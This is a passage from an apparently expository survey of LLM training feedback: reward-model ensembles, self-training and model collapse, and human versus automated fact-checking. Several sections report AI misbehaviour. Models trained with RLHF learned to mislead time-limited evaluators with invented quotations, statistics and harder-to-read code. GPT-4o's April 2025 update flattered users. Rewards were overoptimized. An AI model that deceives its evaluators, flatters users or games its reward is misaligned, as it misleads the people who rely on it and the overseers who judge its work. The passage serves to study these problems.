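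Ensembles target a different kind of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels, a quarter of them flipped, and varied only the random seed. They then combined the five scores $r_i$ by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$r=\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

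Suppose the five models score a false answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2, and all score a true answer 0.4. The false answer has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4, because of a single faulty model. The true answer has the higher minimum score, 0.4 to 0.1, and the higher penalized average with λ = 0.5, 0.4 to 0.28.

The experiments followed the same pattern. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, averaging still led to overoptimization, while the other two methods showed none in samples of up to 12,500 answers. With PPO, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The policy had only 1.4 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's reward model took the place of human judges.

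These ensembles work because their members make different accidental errors. If the labels overrate confidence, all five models learn the same bias, their scores agree, and even the lowest score is too high. At least one member must be trained on labels from a different source to expose such an error.

Judges from other model families provide that to some extent. They are less likely to favour the policy's style, and their disagreements reveal errors that only one of them makes. But Davidson and colleagues' result on shared failures also applies across companies. An outside judge is still worth using for the final evaluation, even if the policy was trained on another model's verdicts, because it shows whether an improvement holds under a different judge.

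Human checks on held-out prompts can reveal errors that all the models share, without requiring people to label the training data. A developer can have people compare a sample of the policy's answers with the starting model's at several points in training, and stop when people's preference for the policy levels off while the reward keeps rising. AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. With a sample of that size, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the check can detect a large drop but not a small one.

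People bring their own biases to such comparisons, including a preference for long answers. If the aim is accuracy, the developer should therefore give them sources and ask which claims are false, as Tian and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles, rather than which answer they prefer. The sample should include answers from late in training as well as from the start, because a judge that was reliable on the original answers may be unreliable on new kinds of error that the policy has learned to make.

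## What repeated rounds of self-training add and lose

A judge's errors can grow within one training run, and they get further chances to grow when the trained model produces the data for the next run. The simplest version of this loop is expert iteration, in which each round fine-tunes the model on its own filtered answers. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the filter accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If the next model copied the accepted answers perfectly, its share of right answers $p'$ would satisfy

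$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, accuracy rises from 30 percent to 39, 49 and 59 percent over three rounds. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, accuracy stays the same, and if the filter keeps wrong answers more often than right ones, accuracy falls every round. A perfect filter ($b=0$) removes every error in one round, provided the model sometimes gives a right answer. But real models copy the filtered answers imperfectly and from limited samples, so they can lose right answers even when the filter makes no mistakes.

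### How the untrained model can overtake

Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 5 percent and a pass@64 of 96 percent. Pass@1 describes ordinary use, while pass@k at a large $k$ is a rough estimate of what the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model reliable on problem A but removes its rare successes on problem B:

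| | Solves A (%) | Solves B (%) | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 17.5 | 47 | 98 |
| Trained model | 90 | 0 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

The trained model is far better at one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at five.

If training solved its objective exactly, a correct reward would raise the success rate on both problems. In practice, all eight samples for problem B are wrong 66 percent of the time, and then they give no training signal. Updates for problem A also change parameters that the model uses for B, which can make correct solutions to B even less likely.

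*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this crossover a central issue in research on reasoning models. It reports that the set of problems a model can solve often shrinks over the course of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. Distillation from a stronger teacher did add new ways of reasoning.

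A high pass@k can also come from guessing. If a model guesses the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize at random from 20 years that include the right one, its pass@64 is 96 percent. Pass@k is therefore better suited to long solutions than to dates.

### An exact checker and no teacher

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tests repeated self-training with a filter that makes no mistakes on the examples it checks. In each task, the model sees two examples of input and output and writes a short program that transforms text, such as names or dates. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model has not seen. No larger model takes part, so any new ability would have to come from the self-training loop.

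The starting model was Qwen3-4B with a small adapter trained on programs of up to three parts. In each of two rounds, Strozzi ran the current model on new tasks, kept only the programs that passed on the unseen examples, and fine-tuned the next model on them. The table gives the share of 200 tasks solved in each test set. The hard set includes programs of four parts.

| | Easy, pass@8 (%) | Easy, pass@64 (%) | Hard, pass@8 (%) | Hard, pass@64 (%) |
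|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The starting model overtakes the trained one somewhere between 8 and 64 samples. On the easy tasks, going from 8 to 64 samples added 22 points for the starting model and 8.5 for the trained one. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model scored higher at 64 samples every time. The average gain also shrank between the first and second rounds, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on easy tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones.

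Strozzi calls this amplification, meaning that training makes solutions the model could already reach more common. Gains did not accelerate from round to round, and the trained model, at its usual number of samples, did not pass the score that the starting model reached with a large number of samples. Either result would have counted as compounding. The totals don't show whether the trained model solved a few tasks that the starting model missed while failing a larger number that the starting model solved. Two rounds are also a short test, and Strozzi notes that a checker that only confirms programs the model has already written gives the model no incentive to explore.

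On 22 of the 200 easy tasks, the starting model wrote at least one program that worked on both visible examples, but none of its 64 attempts also worked on the remaining examples. A filter that checked only the visible examples would have added those wrong programs to the training data.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

The crossover does not always occur. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found it on AIME competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same project beat its base at every $k$. According to the paper, pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings.

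Longer training may matter too. Strozzi describes ProRL, a method that trains for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty. Its developers reported higher pass@k across the whole range of k, and success on some problems that the base model never solved. Strozzi objects that "never solved" often means "not sampled enough". In his own tests, kinds of program that seemed impossible in samples of three to five tasks had success rates of 5 to 38 percent in larger samples. Repeated attempts at one problem can mislead in the same way, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt fails 64 times in a row 53 percent of the time. This objection weakens the evidence from unsolved problems, but it doesn't explain a rise in pass@k over a whole test.

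*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found some evidence for each side. After training seemed to have levelled off, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the paper treats as a modest gain in reasoning. But the paper also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

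The largest reported extension used some solutions from a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each training problem 256 times to find those that the model solved rarely or not at all. They had the teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, pass@256 on three mathematics tests averaged 9.8 points higher than the base models'. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

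Twenty worked solutions per round are far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but they still give the model information from outside the loop. The result shows that a model can get past its starting limits with a little guidance, but not whether it could do so alone. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes that question as debated.

### Code models that select their own training data

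Exact checkers are rare outside mathematics and programming, and even programmers don't always use one. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) studied what happens as AI-written code enters public repositories and then the training data of later models. They trained four code models for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote code, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps.

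They compared two fixed filters with two forms of self-review. One fixed filter required that the code compile, and the other rejected short or repetitive code. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 samples and kept a quarter of them, either those to which it assigned the highest probability or those with the highest score for

$$\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)-\log P(\text{bad}\mid x,y)$$

The table gives single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests, for the better filter of each kind.

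| Model | Start (%) | No filter (%) | Fixed filter (%) | Self-review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended well below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs verification from outside the model. Their theory supports this, since a reviewer that gives everything the model writes the same score leaves the training data unchanged, as the formula implies when $a=b$. The experiments support it less well, because self-review finished ahead of the fixed filters on three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second benchmark, however, StarCoder2 did best with no filter.

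None of the filters tested whether a program did what the prompt asked. When Qwen's code had to compile, the share of selected samples that ran rose from 33 to 90 percent, but a program can run and still return the wrong result. The comparison therefore shows that weak filters fail, whether or not the model does the reviewing, but not how a filter with functional tests would have done. Small differences between filters may also be noise, since SantaCoder with self-scoring went from 6.1 percent after round four to 10.4 percent after round five.

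Much of the damage came in the first round. Without a filter, SantaCoder fell from 17.1 to 9.2 percent before it had trained on the output of a degraded model. Some of the loss may therefore come from this kind of fine-tuning rather than from repeating it. Fine-tuning the same models in the same way on human-written code would separate the two effects.

### Traits that persist without growing

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that a model's habits usually don't grow stronger over repeated rounds of self-training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The team first fine-tuned models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and harmful advice. Each model then wrote training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait out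 of 100, and the team counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

With ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, traits mostly held steady or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but it almost disappeared in a run that started from 26, and none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth. When models trained on free-form documents they had written, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials, usually ruining the text. One "lucky" model ended up writing almost only emojis.

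DPO was the exception, with traits growing reliably across a wide range of settings, often while the answers stayed coherent. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's parameters. Restarting every cycle from the original model removed most of the growth in traits. The pairs simulate users who always prefer the newest model, so the experiment shows the effect of a consistent preference in one direction but doesn't measure how often real users have one.

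### Why the two studies differ

The papers by Song and colleagues and by Roe and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest, because the first measured a loss of ability and the second looked for a gain in strength. Both found that copying a model's output tends to lose something, and many of the implanted traits faded too.

The set-ups also differ in a way that would make the loss larger for code. Roe and colleagues restarted each fine-tuning cycle from the original model, so damage could pass to the next generation only through the training text. Song and colleagues' models accumulated 15,000 steps of training over five rounds, so errors could build up directly in their parameters. The DPO results suggest that this difference matters, although they concern traits and a different training method.

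Copying errors also break code more easily than they change an answer's tone. An answer can stay cheerful with several words changed, but if each of a program's 100 tokens has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal copying error, only 37 percent of programs still work after one round. Finally, Roe and colleagues trained on much smaller datasets, in some runs only a few dozen examples, and they warn that their results may not hold at the scale of frontier training. Neither study tracked whether factual statements stayed true. These resemble code in that a single error, such as a wrong date, can make a sentence false.

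### Model collapse and what prevents it

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data. Rare content usually disappears first. Suppose each generation copies the frequencies it sees in $n$ answers from the last one. An answer with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and once absent it can't return. If $H$ is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, its expected value shrinks every round:

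$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}]=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)H_t$$

No answer is at a disadvantage on average, but chance alone gradually removes variety. For a language model, the rare answers that could be lost would include facts about obscure people.

Human data can bring lost answers back. If it makes up a share $\rho$ of each training set, the expected frequency of an answer becomes $(1-\rho)f_t+\rho f^*$, where $f_t$ is its current frequency and $f^*$ its frequency in human data. With $\rho=0.1$, the lost answer returns to an expected frequency of 1 in 10,000 in the next round and keeps rising towards its original level. A filter can't do this because it only selects from answers the model still gives.

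Collapse is not inevitable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and how the sample size changes over time. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes in its review of countermeasures that it also helps to keep the old data when adding synthetic data.

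Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. The same review cites evidence that even a small reserve can stabilize training, whereas *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares may not be enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. They may disagree partly about what counts as success. Song and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed share of real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true distribution, but that distance can still be large. In their test, a model trained on code that passed an execution check kept 25 percent of its starting score after five rounds, and 18 percent when 5 percent fresh, verified code was added.

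Reliable filtering is the other main defence. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on verified synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written set. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that selection removes variety and speeds up the collapse when an organization with little data selects samples only by comparing them with that data. A fact-checker that rejects claims missing from Wikipedia could similarly remove true but poorly documented facts.

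### When models train on one another's output

Earlier theory showed that if a model trains only on its own output and people pick the samples they like in every round, the model moves towards what they prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models share data.

In one experiment, researchers trained two image generators on small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A colour score stood in for human taste, favouring warm images for the first model and cool images for the second. Each training set was half real and half curated, and the curated half mixed images from both models. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images per round to the first model's 8,000 training images. This extra curation raised the model's warmth score when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the second model, but lowered it in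 a setting with a larger share.

The additional images also reduced the share of real data from 50 to 40 percent, but this happened in the successful settings too, so it can't explain the reversal alone. The reversal more likely happened because many of the added images came from a model with the opposite preference.

Curation can backfire even if the selected data push a model in the right direction, because the other model learns from the changed outputs and its own outputs then alter the first model in a different way. Suppose curation makes the first model's images one unit warmer and one unit darker. The second model learns from these images, and for each unit of added darkness, its outputs make the first model's images half a unit darker and 0.9 units cooler. The darkness settles at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, and the warmth at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the images end up cooler instead of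 warmer. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same reversal, but in their example the feedback grows by a factor of 1.64 in one direction each round, so repeated training would never settle at the equilibrium they calculate.

They also prove that two such models converge if both retain enough real data, under assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet. The gap between the final reward and the reward from training on real data alone is then at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. A developer who collects text from the web can't easily measure that share or tell which other models wrote the synthetic text.

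## Automated and human feedback compared on factual accuracy

"Human feedback" can mean an overall preference, quick approval, or careful fact-checking. A preference records which of two answers a person likes better, for whatever reason. Quick approval is a user's thumbs-up, or an evaluator's verdict after a few minutes with little research. In careful fact-checking, a person compares each claim in an answer with a source. Only this third kind is designed to measure truth. RLHF usually trains models on preferences, and chat products collect quick approval.

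Automated feedback divides in the same way, into judges that compare answers, reward models that predict approval, and programs that look up claims. A study that compares people's preferences with a program's fact-checks therefore changes both the grader and the question the grader answers.

### Nine minutes for one biography

Tian and colleagues report that a professional needed about nine minutes to fact-check one model-written biography, and that 505 biographies cost about $2,000. These figures come from Min and colleagues, who hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, which works out to 13 to 21 seconds per claim. The freelancers could work that fast because a model had already drafted the list of claims and they searched only Wikipedia. Two freelancers checking the same biography agreed 88 to 96 percent of the time.

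People agree much less about which answer they prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one person's choices on 500 pairs of answers with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well, at 60.5 percent, and was far cheaper, with 46,500 comparisons costing $600, or 1.3 cents each.

The form of the question also affects how much weight people give to accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs. The ratings and choices disagreed on 58 percent of pairs. Many of these conflicts may be ties, since two answers can get the same rating. In other cases, people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together.

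*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared automated fact-checkers with human checkers, who could search the whole internet, on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's program, which relies on Wikipedia, agreed with the human majority on 70.0 percent of claims. SAFE, which runs five searches per claim, agreed on 84.5 percent. Some of FActScore's disagreements stem more from gaps in Wikipedia than from errors in assessing the claims.

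| Signal | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two answers | 63% agreement; 30 cents in AlpacaFarm | 61% agreement with people; 1.3 cents |
| Fact-check of one biography | 88–96% agreement; $4 and 9 minutes | FActScore: 70% agreement with people; 2 cents and 40 seconds |
| | | SAFE: 84% agreement with people; 49 cents and 29 minutes |

FactTune's training set contained 2,960 biographies. Checking them by hand at these rates would take 444 hours and cost about $11,800, compared with about $62 for FActScore and $1,460 for SAFE. A large laboratory could afford that, but human checking is less practical for online reinforcement learning, where training would have to wait for the verdicts. The VeriScore run in the previous comparison of live rewards sampled four answers to each of 4,000 questions, so one pass would need about 2,400 hours of human checking.

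People also struggle with harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Checking a single claim in these reports can take hours. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those were unsupported claims. The specialists got 60.8 percent of the tests right, while marking every test claim as unsupported would have scored 80 percent. They missed between about a quarter of the unsupported claims (if they misjudged every supported one) and about half (if they misjudged none).

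Some questions have no source that could settle them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical philosophies. A human or automated fact-checker could verify a drug dose in such an answer, but not whether the advice was wise.

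### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusing a reasonable request, which lowered them most.

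In a second experiment, hidden instructions changed the models' tone. One told them to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and another told them to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
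|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |

The crowdworkers marked errors most often in the cautious answers, which the researchers found to be the most accurate. A reward built from these labels would have favoured an authoritative tone, even though the crowdworkers were asked explicitly about facts.

The researchers' percentages match 12 errors in 59 answers, 14 in 57 and 6 in 48, so the order of the three tones in their column could be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is too large for that. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

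Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, few had time. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The experiment is evidence against hurried checking rather than human checking in general, because human researchers found the errors that the crowdworkers missed.

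Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

### Training a model to win approval

If raters miss errors in confident answers, RLHF could teach a model to make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate answers that models gave before and after training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the main training runs.

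Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages. For programs, they lacked enough human labels, so they simulated a hurried evaluator by giving a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

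| Reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators did not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

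After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one answer, it supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied on small tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. One of these programs passed 26.8 percent of the full test suite, while the program from before training passed 58.3 percent and was easier to recognize as wrong.

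The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators therefore had the evidence but not enough time to use it. Wen and colleagues did not test how people would do with more time. However, the verdicts on arguments came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on them still misled evaluators. Careful labels may not be enough if a reward model learns them imperfectly and the policy then writes arguments unlike the ones people labelled.

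Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. Reinforcement learning itself therefore did not cause the problem. However, the study did not test an AI judge, and the program reward contained no human labels. A judge that skims answers and favors fluent arguments could well produce the same result.

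### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The best-known case of training on human approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

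*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account, reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how an extra reward can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.4 points above a flattering reply, while users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.6. If the ratings get a weight of $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, flattery wins when

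$$0.6\,w>0.4\,(1-w)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>0.4$$

Below that weight, users' preference for flattery hardly shows in the model's behaviour. Slightly above it, training pushes the other way.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. The trial was a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on whether users were pleased. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

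OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about human feedback than people often assume. OpenAI changed several things at once, did not publish separate tests of each change, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also reported on flattery and harmful encouragement, not on the share of false statements.

For its next generation of models, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

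### Where human feedback has improved accuracy

Human feedback has also made models more truthful. In 2022, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it invented details 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Both results compare InstructGPT with a raw text predictor, which was the alternative at the time. The drop in invented details also came mainly from the answers people wrote for SFT, since the SFT model invented details less often than the version that went on to preference training.

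Human labels are more useful for improving accuracy when they show where the errors are. Hosking and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2023), who ran RLHF with detailed criteria and scores for individual spans of text. Scoring spans makes it possible to penalize an invented date without also penalizing the true sentences around it.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, offer a rough test of this idea. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such models describe objects that are not in the picture. LLaVA-RLHF, trained on human preferences between answers, did so in 38.1 percent of its descriptions. RLHF-V, trained on people's detailed corrections of answers, did so in 12.2 percent. Both models have 13 billion parameters. When people checked a wider set of answers, the hallucination rates were 72.6 percent for LLaVA-RLHF and 55.5 percent for RLHF-V.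 However, LLaVA-RLHF was more accurate on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about images. The two projects also used different data and algorithms, so the comparison can't show how much the corrections contributed.

### Comparing the labels directly

Yu and colleagues compared human and automated labels more directly by training LLaVA 1.5 7B once on the human data from RLHF-V and once on AI labels for the same instructions. To produce the AI labels, a program split each answer into claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A 34-billion-parameter model then answered each question based on the image. The answer with fewer rejected claims was labeled as preferred.

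After training on the human data, 28.5 percent of the model's descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 10.1 percent after training on the AI labels. But the two datasets also contained different texts. The AI compared LLaVA's own answers with one another, whereas the human data consisted of corrections to answers from a few other models, which made different mistakes.

A third run helps separate these factors. Yu and colleagues kept the AI method's pairs but replaced each chosen answer with the one people had corrected, and the rate went back up to 25.7 percent. Changing the text of the chosen answers therefore accounts for 15.6 of the 18.4 points between the human and AI results, even though they say the replacements were more accurate. FLAME and Mask-DPO had found the same thing in text, where a model learned badly from accurate answers that differed in kind from its own.

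The table lists this result alongside the closest comparisons from other studies. When the outcome column has two figures, they are in the same order as the entries in the feedback column.

| Study and task | Feedback compared | Who judged the result | Outcome | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, image descriptions | Human corrections; AI claim checks | Automated benchmark | 28.5% and 10.1% with invented objects | The human data came from other models' answers |
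| Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Human preferences; AI preferences | Annotators who didn't know the source | No significant difference | Only 70 pairs, ranked for coverage and coherence as well as accuracy |
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | Human preferences; Wikipedia checks | Automated checker | Precision of 74.8% and 89.5% | General preferences against training on the test's own task |
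| Lin and colleagues, biographies | Human preferences; self-grades and fact-checks | Automated checker | FActScore of 33.2 and 47.9 | Different SFT data and answer lengths |
| Wen and colleagues, questions on a passage | Human preferences; known correct answers | People with three minutes | Wrong answers fooled people far more after training on preferences | A real checker doesn't know the correct answer |

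AlpacaFarm's comparison of human and GPT-4 labels is missing because it measured preference alone.

None of the text studies compares two sets of labels that differ only in whether a person or a program checked the facts. Lee and colleagues come closest, but both of their graders gave an overall preference rather than a judgment of factual accuracy. At FactTune's scale, having people check the same answers as the program would cost about $11,800, as estimated above.

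### Does it matter who grades?

These results suggest that what a grader checks, and with what evidence, matters more than whether the grader is human. If so, changing the check should make a large difference even when the same model does all the grading. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the claim-by-claim questions with a single request to grade the whole answer, as in self-rewarding training. People agreed with 96.7 percent of the pairs from the claim checks and 66.7 percent of those from the overall grades. Before training, 54.5 percent of the model's descriptions contained invented objects. Training with claim checks lowered that rate to 20.6 percent, while training with overall grades lowered it only to 53.1 percent.

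The Binary RAR experiments had a similar result in text. Rewarding high ratings from a general judge made long answers less accurate, while rewarding agreement with retrieved documents made them more accurate. In both cases, all the graders were language models. The two vision models trained on human feedback showed a similar pattern, as did Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers and researchers, who differed mainly in how carefully they checked.

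Better evidence also makes automated fact-checking more accurate. Huang and colleagues built a program that reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. On their benchmark of research reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, which uses search snippets. Part of this lead may come from the benchmark, because experts revised its labels after seeing arguments from the same kind of program.

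OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a rare case in which people and a model judged the same claims. A model with web access extracted claims from ChatGPT answers and checked them. People then assessed the same claims independently and agreed with the model on 75 percent of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify errors that people had missed. This suggests that a model with good evidence can outperform people at fact-checking. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the model was right when they disagreed, and people checked only the claims the model had extracted, so the comparison leaves out errors in claims it overlooked.

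The explanation needs some qualification. The grader's quality matters even when the check stays the same. When a 12-billion-parameter model replaced the 34-billion one in Yu and colleagues' claim checks, agreement with people fell from 96.7 to 90.0 percent, and the rate of descriptions with invented objects rose from 20.6 to 33.0 percent. The choice of answers to label also matters, as the run with human-corrected answers showed. Labels from GPT-4V agreed with people more often than the 12-billion model's labels did, at 92.3 percent, but produced a worse model, with invented objects in 37.9 percent of descriptions.

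Vision is also an easy case for automated feedback, because the image contains the evidence for nearly every claim. To check a biography, a program first has to search for the evidence. It may find nothing and reject a true birthdate that a local historian could have confirmed in a parish register. Human checking could make a large difference on such questions, but none of these experiments tested this.

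### Combining people and programs

The simplest way to combine human and AI feedback is to train on both. Yu and colleagues found that adding RLHF-V's human corrections to their AI labels reduced hallucinations further, although the human data had worked much less well alone. Lee and colleagues saw no such benefit from mixing human and AI preferences for summaries. This is probably because corrections add information that AI labels lack, while a second set of preferences mostly repeats the first. Yu and colleagues' gain could also come from the extra training data.

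A developer with a limited budget can have people review only the hard cases, such as claims on which two automated checkers disagree. Suppose each checker misjudges 10 percent of claims, and both are wrong on the same 2 percent, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. They then disagree on 16 percent of claims. If people review those claims with 90 percent accuracy, they mislabel 1.6 percent of all claims, and the 2 percent that both checkers misjudged also stay wrong. The total error rate falls from 10 to 3.6 percent, with more than half of the remaining errors in claims that no person reviewed.

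Huang and colleagues used a version of this method to improve their specialists' labels. When a program disagrees with the current label, it must submit evidence, and the specialist decides whether that evidence is stronger than the existing case. Over four rounds with increasingly capable programs, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8 to 90.9 percent. The specialists also reviewed the disputed claims several more times, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result fits the other evidence that people who miss errors when working alone can often recognize them once someone has found the relevant passage.

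This arrangement is risky because the program's supporting quotations may be fake, as many were in the arguments that Wen and colleagues' evaluators received. An expert who judges the program's case should therefore open the cited documents rather than rely on its summary of them. The program also shouldn't be rewarded for persuading the expert, or training may improve its arguments instead of its fact-checking.

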